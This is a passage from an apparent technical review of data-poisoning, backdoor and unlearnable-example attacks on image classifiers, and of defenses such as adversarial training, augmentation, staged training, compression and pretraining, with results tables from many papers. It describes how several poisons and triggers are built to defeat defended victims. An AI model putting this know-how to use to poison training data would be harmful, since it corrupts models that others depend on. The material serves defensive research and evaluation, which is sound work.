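The defense lowered natural accuracy from 92.01% to 88.32% for a network trained from scratch against gradient matching. It also increased training time from 16 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes, partly because every simulated attack step has to differentiate through a gradient.

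The next table compares defenses against Bullseye Polytope when the victim retrains only the last layer. Differentially private training limits the size of each update and adds noise to it, so a few examples can't change the network much.

| Defense | Attack success (%) | Natural accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 91.97 | 8 |
| Private training, noise 0.001 | 100 | 91.26 | 8 |
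| Private training, noise 0.01 | 85 | 69.78 | 8 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 8/255 | 5 | 77.80 | 42 |
| Ordinary adversarial training, 16/255 | 5 | 58.98 | 43 |
| Simulated poisons, $s=0.5$ | 70 | 89.83 | 35 |
| Simulated poisons, $s=0.75$ | 10 | 88.64 | 40 |
| Spectral signatures (filter) | 0 | 92.09 | 9 |

Ordinary adversarial training at 8/255 stopped the attack about as well as the new defense, since the attack success rates of 5% and 10% differ by a single trial. But it reduced accuracy by 14 points, compared with 3 for the new defense. A victim who also wants protection from test-time attacks might accept the larger loss.

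Private training did badly on both counts. However, the implementation clips the gradient of a whole batch instead of each example's, which doesn't give the usual formal guarantee, so this wasn't quite a test of differential privacy.

The filter, which removes training images with unusual features, beat every kind of robust training in this setting. Geiping and colleagues note that the setting favors filters because the poisons cluster around the target, and they set the number of poisons the filter should expect. When the victim trained a new network under a gradient matching attack, filters protected it much less than training on simulated poisons did.

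### Poisons in feature space

Feature-collision attacks choose a perturbation that brings a poison $x_p$ close to the target $x_t$ in the surrogate's features $h$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \|h(x_p+\delta)-h(x_t)\|_2^2.$$

Geiping and colleagues plotted the features of 500 such poisons along two directions, one of which joins the centers of the two classes. In the undefended network, the poisons overlapped the target but kept their own class label, so the retrained classifier assigned the target to their class. In the defended network, the poisons no longer gathered around the target, and the network classified the few that came close as members of the target's class, despite their training labels.

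With gradient matching, the poisons in the undefended network instead formed a cluster on the side of their class farthest from the target, and this moved the decision boundary past the target. The defended network's boundary did not move. These observations come from projections of a few runs, so they illustrate how the attacks fail but don't measure how often.

A poison made on an undefended surrogate is optimized for that network's features or gradients. The defended victim computes different ones, so the same perturbation no longer produces the feature collision or gradient match that the attack relies on. Geiping and colleagues concede that changing the data augmentation, learning rate or optimizer would also spoil such a poison. The poison's failure against a defended victim is therefore weak evidence that the defense works.

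For this reason, they let the poisoner adapt wherever they could. When the victim trained from scratch, the poisoner trained a surrogate with the same defense and settings. When the victim started from a pretrained network, the poisoner had that same defended network. The low success rates in the attack table already reflect this advantage, except for MetaPoison, where they used ready-made poisons. Attacks on the last layer must have failed because the features had become harder to move, since the poisoner knew the exact features and there was no mismatch between surrogate and victim. In a further test, a victim took a defended network and retrained its last layer on poisoned data with no defense, and Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 20% of trials.

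The poisoner gained nothing by also running the simulated attacks while making the poison, because this made the optimization too difficult. Error-minimizing noise also worked better when made without them. Ordinary adversarial training was easier to overcome. If its training radius was smaller than the poison budget, the poisoner could do so by adding adversarial noise during the optimization.

### Backdoors that adversarial training strengthens

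Adversarial training against backdoors has to simulate perturbations that at least roughly resemble the trigger. If it allows only small changes to each pixel, it never simulates a visible patch, which an attacker can use as a trigger. Geiping and colleagues added a 4×4 patch to 5% of the training images and trained the model against simulated patches. Training with random noise patches lowered the success rate of a noise trigger from 69.9% to 29.8%, but a Firefox logo still succeeded 66.1% of the time. Training with patches cut from other training images lowered both rates to about 26%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

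Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found that ordinary adversarial training can make a backdoor stronger. On CIFAR-10, they put a 3×3 sticker on half of the target class's training images, or 5% of the training set, and kept the correct labels. This is a clean-label attack. A dirty-label attack puts the trigger on images of other classes and relabels them as the target class. A standard network assigned 64.1% of stickered test images to the target class, while one adversarially trained with perturbations of up to 8/255 assigned 99.9%. On ImageNet, with a 21×21 sticker, adversarial training raised the figure from 3.9% to 65.4%.

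Success also rose from 15.2% to 88.9% with only 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, and from 31.1% to 69.8% with a single-pixel trigger.

Weng and colleagues explain this by the features each network uses. Like Zhang and colleagues' sticker, this one survives the inner maximization, so it becomes a robust feature of the target class. Clean labels probably matter as well, because a standard network can classify a correctly labeled image by its ordinary features, including the non-robust ones, and so has little need for the sticker. Adversarial training removes many of those features, making the sticker more useful. In its meta-review of the paper, NeurIPS (2020) preferred this narrower account, in which robust networks pick up triggers that go with one class, to the claim of a general trade-off.

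Adversarial training also changed which other defenses worked. On the robust CIFAR-10 network, only 50.1% of the images that spectral signatures removed were poisoned. Half of the target class was poisoned, so removing its images at random would have worked about as well. But a method that reconstructs the trigger from the finished network and then trains the network to ignore it cut the sticker trigger's success rate from 99.9% to 0%.

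### Matching the perturbation to the trigger

In a preprint of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied the kind of perturbation used in training. Besides the usual changes to pixel values, they tried spatial perturbations, which move pixels slightly. The victims were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows the results for a 3×3 checkerboard sticker and for a faint picture of Hello Kitty blended into the whole image. Figures marked "about" come from the preprint's description of its plots.

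| Trigger | Perturbation in training | Natural accuracy (%) | Backdoor success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticker | None | 94.82 | 100.00 |
| Sticker | Pixel values, 12/255 | about 80 | about 100 |
| Sticker | Pixel values, 16/255 | about 70 | about 0 |
| Sticker | Spatial, 0.025 | 84.21 | 3.03 |
| Blended picture | None | 94.50 | 98.47 |
| Blended picture | Pixel values, 4/255 | 87.17 | 4.56 |

Moving pixels distorts a small sticker, but a pattern spread over the whole image survives it. With spatial training alone, the blended picture still succeeded about 80% of the time. Training against changes to pixel values works better on the blended picture than on the sticker. The 10% blend that Gao and colleagues specify in the 2023 journal version changes no pixel by more than about 26/255, and a training radius of only 4/255 was enough to protect the victim. Searching for the worst perturbation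 matters here too, since the sticker still had 44.98% success against random spatial perturbations that reduced accuracy about as much.

A victim who doesn't know the trigger can combine both kinds. In the preprint, this reduced the average success rate of seven CIFAR-10 backdoors from 97.24% to 2.44%, but also reduced accuracy from 94.41% to 81.60%. With differentially private training, the average success rate was 75.51% and accuracy was 70.74%.

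The two groups agree more than their titles suggest. For stickers and pixel-value perturbations up to 12/255, Gao and colleagues also found that a larger radius strengthened the backdoor. They call the earlier finding incomplete because it ignored the size of the radius, which isn't quite fair. Weng and colleagues tested a radius of 16/255 in their supplement, and the sticker still succeeded every time, though natural accuracy fell to 62.8%.

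The disagreement at 16/255 more likely comes from the share of poisoned data. Weng and colleagues poisoned 50% of the target class, while Gao and colleagues' clean-label test poisoned 5% of it, or 0.5% of the training set. The journal version supports this explanation. Spatial training defended against most dirty-label stickers but not those on 10% of the images, and the combined defense only partly removed the backdoor when the share reached 5%. However, the networks also differed, and neither group varied the share at 16/255.

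Adversarial training is therefore most likely to strengthen a backdoor when the trigger is a small, high-contrast patch on correctly labeled images and the victim perturbs only pixel values. It is most likely to help when the perturbation can disrupt the trigger and few of the images contain it.

### Later tests and robust surrogates

Newer results are mixed. In *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025), once the training set contained poison, a backdoor always succeeded against standard training but succeeded at most 5% of the time against PGD adversarial training. At the lowest level of poisoning, the robust network misclassified 7% of its training data, compared with 1% for the standard network, which suggests that the robust network never fitted many of the poisoned examples. *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* derives a similar effect for kernel models with repeated,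 mislabeled poisons. In these models, adversarial training makes the output less sensitive to changes along the poison's direction, but also makes the model somewhat less useful.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) shows that a backdoor can survive adversarial training even without a visible patch. Its backdoor, Grond, uses an adversarial perturbation as the trigger. Adversarial training made three CIFAR-10 architectures much more robust to PGD but did not lower Grond's success. If the perturbation pushes images towards the target class, it may strengthen features that the victim already uses, as the stability attack of Tao and colleagues does.

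Gao and colleagues also gave the attacker a robust surrogate. Their adaptive attack uses gradient matching to perturb 1% of the training images, keeps the trigger out of the training data, and repeatedly retrains the surrogate in the same way as the victim. With a poison budget of 16/255, it succeeded 48.68% of the time when surrogate and victim both used standard training, and 2.49% when both trained adversarially at 8/255. They suspect the attacker's optimization problem is too hard to solve well. Zhang and colleagues' single-target attack, also based on gradient matching with a robust surrogate, did far better at the same poison budget, but its victims trained at a quarter of the radius and it poisoned four times as much of the data.

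## Victims that defend by augmentation, purification or pretraining

Fu and colleagues designed robust error-minimizing noise (REM) for a victim that uses adversarial training, which means training on images with small, harmful changes to pixel values. Someone who scrapes protected images can instead distort them far more strongly, slow down the layers that learn the noise first, compress or clean the images before training, or start from a network that already recognizes objects. In at least one test on CIFAR-10, each of these methods recovered much more accuracy from REM data than adversarial training at 4/255 did.

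### Augmentations chosen to raise the loss

Most victims are trained on randomly cropped and flipped images, and REM's surrogate simulates both augmentations. Some stronger augmentations don't help the victim much either. In *Learning the Unlearnable* (Qin, Gao and colleagues, 2023), a standard ResNet-18 trained on REM data scored 25.44% without them, 26.54% when a patch of each image was erased, 29.02% when pairs of images were blended, and 34.48% when part of one image was pasted into another.

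Their own defense, UEraser, has the same two-level form as adversarial training, but the inner maximization chooses an augmentation $T$ from a set $\mathcal{A}$ instead of a pixel perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i\ \max_{T\in\mathcal{A}}L\big(f_\theta(T(x_i+\delta_i)),\,y_i\big).$$

Each UEraser augmentation distorts the image with fractal patterns, applies a transformation chosen at random from a list of common ones, and then shuffles the red, green and blue channels. UEraser draws five random augmentations for each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, rather than using gradients to find the worst augmentation. After an initial phase, it draws only one to save time.

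These operations can change a pixel by far more than 8/255, so they can break up a planted pattern that would still work against adversarial training. The objects in the photographs remain recognizable, and the defense reduces accuracy on clean data only slightly, from 94.78% for a standard victim to 93.66% for UEraser's.

On REM data, UEraser reached 91.02%, compared with 49.17% for adversarial training at 4/255. Most of the improvement comes from the variety of the augmentations, since the victim scored 85.49% with a single random draw per image throughout training. By contrast, random pixel perturbations of the same size as those in adversarial training hardly helped in the experiments of Tao and colleagues.

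Qin and colleagues also let the poisoner adapt by including the augmentations when making error-minimizing noise. UEraser still reached at least 89.07% accuracy. Noise made against all three augmentations was much weaker against a standard victim, which scored 44.26% instead of 21.21%. However, they adapted only ordinary error-minimizing noise and didn't try combining the augmentations with an adversarially trained surrogate.

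### Slowing the layers that learn the noise

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, studied when during training a victim learns the noise. When they trained a ResNet-18 on unlearnable images, its accuracy on clean test images rose for about three epochs. Training accuracy then jumped and test accuracy fell. The network had begun to learn what the images showed before it learned the noise.

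To test which layers matter, they also copied either the first two or the last two blocks of a network trained on clean data into a new network, froze them, and trained the rest on unlearnable images. The network with the clean early blocks did better. Their explanation is that early layers that have learned the noise pass misleading signals to later layers, even well-trained ones.

Their defense, staged training, watches for the moment when the noise takes over. Noise that predicts the label makes the network's features form tight, well-separated clusters, one for each class. After each epoch, the victim computes

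$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\frac{d_{ij}}{\xi_i s_i+\xi_j s_j},$$

where $K$ is the number of classes, $d_{ij}$ is the smallest distance between features of classes $i$ and $j$, and $s_i$ and $\xi_i$ are the average and largest distances from the center of class $i$. The calculation uses 1,000 of the perturbed CIFAR-10 training images, so the victim needs no clean data.

If the value exceeds a threshold, the victim goes back to the previous checkpoint and multiplies the learning rate of layer $i$, out of $l$ layers, by

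$$\alpha_i=1-\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(\tfrac{i}{\beta\tau}-l\big)}.$$

Here $\tau$ counts the alarms and $\beta$ is set to ½ for CIFAR-10. At that value, the algorithm as printed allows only one alarm, which nearly freezes the first half of the network. In a 20-layer network, the multiplier is below 0.0001 for layer 5 and almost 1 for layer 15. The early layers therefore keep the features they learned in the first few epochs.

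On REM data, a ResNet-18 with staged training reached 82.11%, compared with 48.16% for adversarial training at 4/255. The method was less dependable on other architectures, with a wide ResNet reaching only 39.84% and a DenseNet-121 only 41.23%. Adding random color changes and then fine-tuning the whole network gave more consistent results, between 72.94% and 85.86% across six architectures. The alarm may contribute to the inconsistency, because Dang and colleagues compute its distances after compressing the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points together but doesn't preserve the distances between clusters well.

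The full procedure can also reduce accuracy when few images are protected. With REM noise on 20% of CIFAR-10, it reached 81.04% accuracy, compared with 92.15% for standard training.

### Compressing or cleaning the images

A victim can also try to remove the noise before training. JPEG compression divides an image into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of waves. It then rounds the strength $c$ of each wave to a multiple of a step size $q$:

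$$c\ \mapsto\ q\cdot\mathrm{round}(c/q).$$

The rounding steps are largest for the finest waves, so faint noise there is often too weak to change the rounded value. Converting the image to grayscale averages the color channels, which partly cancels noise that pushes them in opposite directions, such as by raising red and lowering green.

Diffusion purification adds random noise to the poisoned image to obscure the poisoner's pattern, then uses a generative model to remove the noise step by step. The result should look like the model's training images, so the victim needs a model trained on suitable clean images.

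In *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Wang and colleagues tested several of these methods on REM data. Victims reached 80.99% accuracy with JPEG compression, and the diffusion methods ECLIPSE and AVATAR brought them to 82.05% and 87.16% respectively. Accuracy with JPEG compression stayed between 79% and 82% for eleven of the twelve older poisons tested, so the remaining loss probably comes from the compression itself. Grayscale was much less consistent, raising accuracy to 89.09% on ordinary error-minimizing noise but leaving it at 20.99% on adversarial poisons.

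The next table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 victims trained on REM-protected CIFAR-10 images in three papers.

| Defense | Qin and colleagues | Dang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.12 | 21.86 | 25.81 |
| Adversarial training | 49.17 | 48.16 | 59.12 |
| UEraser | 91.02 | 67.48 | 43.34 |
| Staged training | n/a | 82.11 | n/a |
| Grayscale | 80.78 | n/a | 66.16 |
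| JPEG compression | n/a | n/a | 80.99 |
| Diffusion purification | n/a | 80.78 | 82.05 to 87.16 |

The results for UEraser differ by almost 50 points, and training length may explain part of the gap. The 2026 test used 80 epochs, while Qin and colleagues used 200 and write that even the faster version of UEraser needs more than 150 to converge. But 80 epochs were enough to reach 82.08% on ordinary error-minimizing noise, so REM noise may take longer to overcome. The results for JPEG compression and diffusion purification are more consistent.

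Not all of the adversarial training figures are independent. Dang and colleagues presumably copied their REM results for four architectures from Fu and colleagues, since the numbers match to the hundredth of a point. Dang and colleagues' DenseNet-121 scored only 44.03% after adversarial training on clean data, compared with 83.27% in Fu and colleagues' experiments, so that training run probably went wrong.

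These defenses are also faster than adversarial training. In tests by Dang and colleagues, adversarial training on REM data took an average of 5.05 hours across six architectures, compared with 3.17 for the full staged procedure, 2.65 for diffusion purification and 1.62 for UEraser.

### Victims that start from a pretrained network

These victims all started from random weights, but many practitioners adapt a network that someone else has trained on a large dataset. Qin and colleagues tested this briefly in 2023. A ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached about 66% on error-minimizing noise, compared with 22% for a network trained from scratch. Combining pretraining with UEraser gave about 95%.

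Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned all the layers of ImageNet-pretrained networks on protected images. A pretrained ResNet-18 reached 74.46% accuracy when fine-tuned on REM data and 84.10% when fine-tuned on clean data. On CIFAR-100 the noise made almost no difference, with 55.22% accuracy for REM data and 55.73% for clean data.

A pretrained network already has features that distinguish animals from vehicles, so it can lower its training loss by using the images' content and relies less on the noise. Two results support this explanation. Accuracy on protected data fell steadily as Li and colleagues replaced more of the pretrained layers with random ones. The subject of the pretraining images also mattered. Victims pretrained on CIFAR-100 reached 60.88% accuracy on REM data, while those pretrained on photographs of house numbers reached 37.91%.

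It is unclear which version of REM Li and colleagues used, because they don't state the surrogate's radius. For comparison, they give 15.18% as the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on REM data, which is exactly what Fu and colleagues reported for noise made without simulated attacks. The 74.46% may also come from that version.

Giving the poisoner a pretrained surrogate helped only partly, lowering the victim's accuracy on REM data from 74.46% to 56.08%. Li and colleagues therefore designed a new poison, BAIT, which uses one pattern $\delta^j$ for each class $j$:

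$$\min_{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^j),\,y^j\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta\in\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\,L\big(f_\theta(x^i+\delta^i),\,y^i\big).$$

On the right-hand side, the poisoner trains the surrogate on images that carry the pattern of their own class. On the left-hand side, the poisoner adds the pattern of class $j$ to an image of another class $i$ and adjusts the pattern until the surrogate classifies the image as $j$. Such a pattern can override the image's own content. The published images carry the pattern of their own class and keep their correct labels, so the victim can learn to rely on the pattern alone.

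BAIT reduced the pretrained ResNet-18's accuracy to 14.40% within a budget of 8/255. Strong JPEG compression weakens the attack. At the lowest quality tested, the victim's accuracy recovered to 68.08%, compared with 73.95% on clean images compressed the same way. Li and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained victim. By the rule for linear features, a victim whose training radius is at least 8/255 should be able to ignore the pattern, because the pattern carries no information about clean images.

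### Freezing the early layers

In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) froze some of the pretrained layers. The table's columns show which of the ResNet-18's four blocks kept their pretrained weights while the rest of the network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Training data | None frozen | Blocks 3 and 4 | Blocks 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 93.40 | 93.42 | 90.54 |
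| Ordinary error-minimizing noise | 18.47 | 43.15 | 64.93 |
| REM | 17.25 | 24.83 | 45.76 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91 | 12.41 | 79.27 |

Freezing the early blocks helps the victim most, as Dang and colleagues also found. Wang and colleagues explain that the frozen layers act as a filter. Layers trained on natural photographs respond to the edges and textures in them, which most of the noise doesn't resemble, so they pass on the content of the image and suppress much of the noise. REM noise gets through this filter better than autoregressive noise, perhaps because REM's surrogate learns some real features of the classes.

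The two pretraining studies found effects of different sizes. REM victims scored only about 30% here with any single block frozen, while Li and colleagues' victims scored 74.46% with nothing frozen. Li and colleagues used a small learning rate, 0.001, which probably kept their victims closer to the pretrained weights. Faster training may overwrite the features that protect a victim. The small learning rate would also fit their victims' lower accuracy on clean data.

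Making the noise with the victim's pretrained weights restored much of the protection, but this noise transferred poorly to networks with other weights. Wang and colleagues' own method therefore makes the perturbed image resemble natural image content in the early layers, so that the perturbation reaches the later ones. They report that the method remains effective when the early layers are frozen.

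### Tight clusters and mutual information

Another 2026 method, a poison called MI-UE, is designed to produce the clusters used as a warning sign in staged training. Zhu and colleagues based it on their explanation that unlearnable examples work by reducing the mutual information between the features of clean and poisoned images.

MI-UE minimizes the spread of the poisoned features within each class instead of mutual information, which is difficult to estimate in high dimensions. A Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log\det(2\pi e\,\Sigma)$, which falls as its points move closer together. The mutual information has a proven bound that depends on this spread, assuming the features in each class are nearly Gaussian. MI-UE makes the features of each class point in similar directions and pushes different classes apart.

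A standard ResNet-18 trained on this noise reached 9.95% accuracy. The estimated mutual information was 0.497, compared with 0.629 for REM and 0.712 for clean data. Shallower networks lost less accuracy and less mutual information. Zhu and colleagues write that MI-UE also remains stronger than earlier poisons under adversarial training.

But a network that has learned clean images well also produces tight clusters. The measurements also cover only standard victims. Entangled-feature poisons left the mutual information high, and Zhu and colleagues class them as ineffective against standard training. Yet these poisons lower a robust victim's accuracy by about 13 points at equal budgets. Explaining such results would require measuring features from a robust victim. It would also be interesting to test MI-UE against staged training, whose alarm is meant to detect the same kind of clusters.

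### Adding a color shift

*Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* introduces DUNE, a poison that combines two perturbations. The first, limited to 8/255, resembles Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted method and uses the same three-place shift. The second adds a separate fixed amount to each of an image's red, green and blue channels, and these amounts differ by class.

The surrogate is an ensemble of five checkpoints from the training of one ResNet-18. Averaging their gradients favors perturbations that work on all five. A gradient-free search tries different amounts of color shift and keeps those that best move images towards the wrong class.

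The budget of 8/255 doesn't apply to the color shift, so comparisons with other poisons are uneven. DUNE instead penalizes shifts that make the image look too different by three similarity measures. One of these allows a signal-to-noise ratio as low as 20 decibels, which corresponds to a typical pixel change of about 25/255. The other two may be stricter in practice.

An ablation shows how much the color shift matters. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 victims on CIFAR-10.

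| Perturbation | Standard victim | Adversarially trained victim |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbation, five checkpoints | 12.77 | 77.50 |
| Color shift, five checkpoints | 20.70 | 28.96 |
| Both, one network | 26.28 | 40.70 |
| Both, five checkpoints | 12.54 | 24.41 |

The pixel perturbation does little to a robust victim, as expected of adversarial poisons from a standard surrogate. Almost all the damage comes from the color shift. None of the surrogates appears to be adversarially trained, so this is another case, like the visible sticker, where a poisoner harms a robust victim with changes that the victim's inner maximization doesn't cover.

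Subtracting each channel's average from every image should also remove most of a constant color shift. Wang and colleagues combined this kind of normalization with JPEG compression, and accuracy rose to 67.97%, compared with 28.88% for compression alone. Accuracy was about 80% with the other poisons in that test, so the combination did not undo all the damage.

### Recent results against robust victims

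Wang and colleagues also retested the older poisons against adversarially trained victims. The table sets their results beside earlier CIFAR-10 tests with ResNet-18 victims. The figures at 4/255 come from Fu and colleagues, except those for stable error-minimizing noise (SEM), which come from Liu and colleagues, and those for entangled features, which come from Wen. All figures at 8/255 come from Wen.

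| Poison | Earlier test, 4/255 | Earlier test, 8/255 | 2026 test, ResNet-18 | 2026 test, VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error-minimizing noise | 88.62 | 84.91 | 69.72 | 65.58 |
| Adversarial poisons | 88.02 | 83.11 | 82.81 | 80.97 |
| REM | 48.16 | 84.21 | 59.12 | 63.54 |
| SEM | 31.92 | n/a | 32.43 | 65.03 |
| Entangled features | 75.39 | 71.57 | n/a | n/a |
| DUNE | n/a | n/a | 24.96 | 21.72 |

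The 2026 figures are averages of three runs. Wang and colleagues don't state the victim's training radius, only that they followed the published code of Tao and colleagues, and comparing their figures with earlier results doesn't point to a single radius. The figure for adversarial poisons suggests 8/255, the SEM figure matches 4/255, and the REM figure falls between the two. Ordinary error-minimizing noise did more damage than in either earlier test. The table also has no clean-data row, so it is safer to compare poisons within a column than across columns.

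Other tests add to the uncertainty. At 4/255, Dang and colleagues' victim scored 73.84% on adversarial poisons, 14 points below Fu and colleagues' result at the same radius. Zhu and colleagues' retest of REM is closer to the earlier figures.

SEM's advantage over REM depends on the victim's architecture. With noise generated on a ResNet-18 surrogate, SEM was 27 points stronger than REM against a ResNet-18 victim but slightly weaker against a VGG-19. Even without a defense, the VGG-19 reached 35.89% accuracy on SEM data, while the ResNet-18 reached 15.94%.

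All the figures in the table are natural accuracies, so the 2026 retest would not have detected the loss of robustness that Tao and colleagues found under REM.
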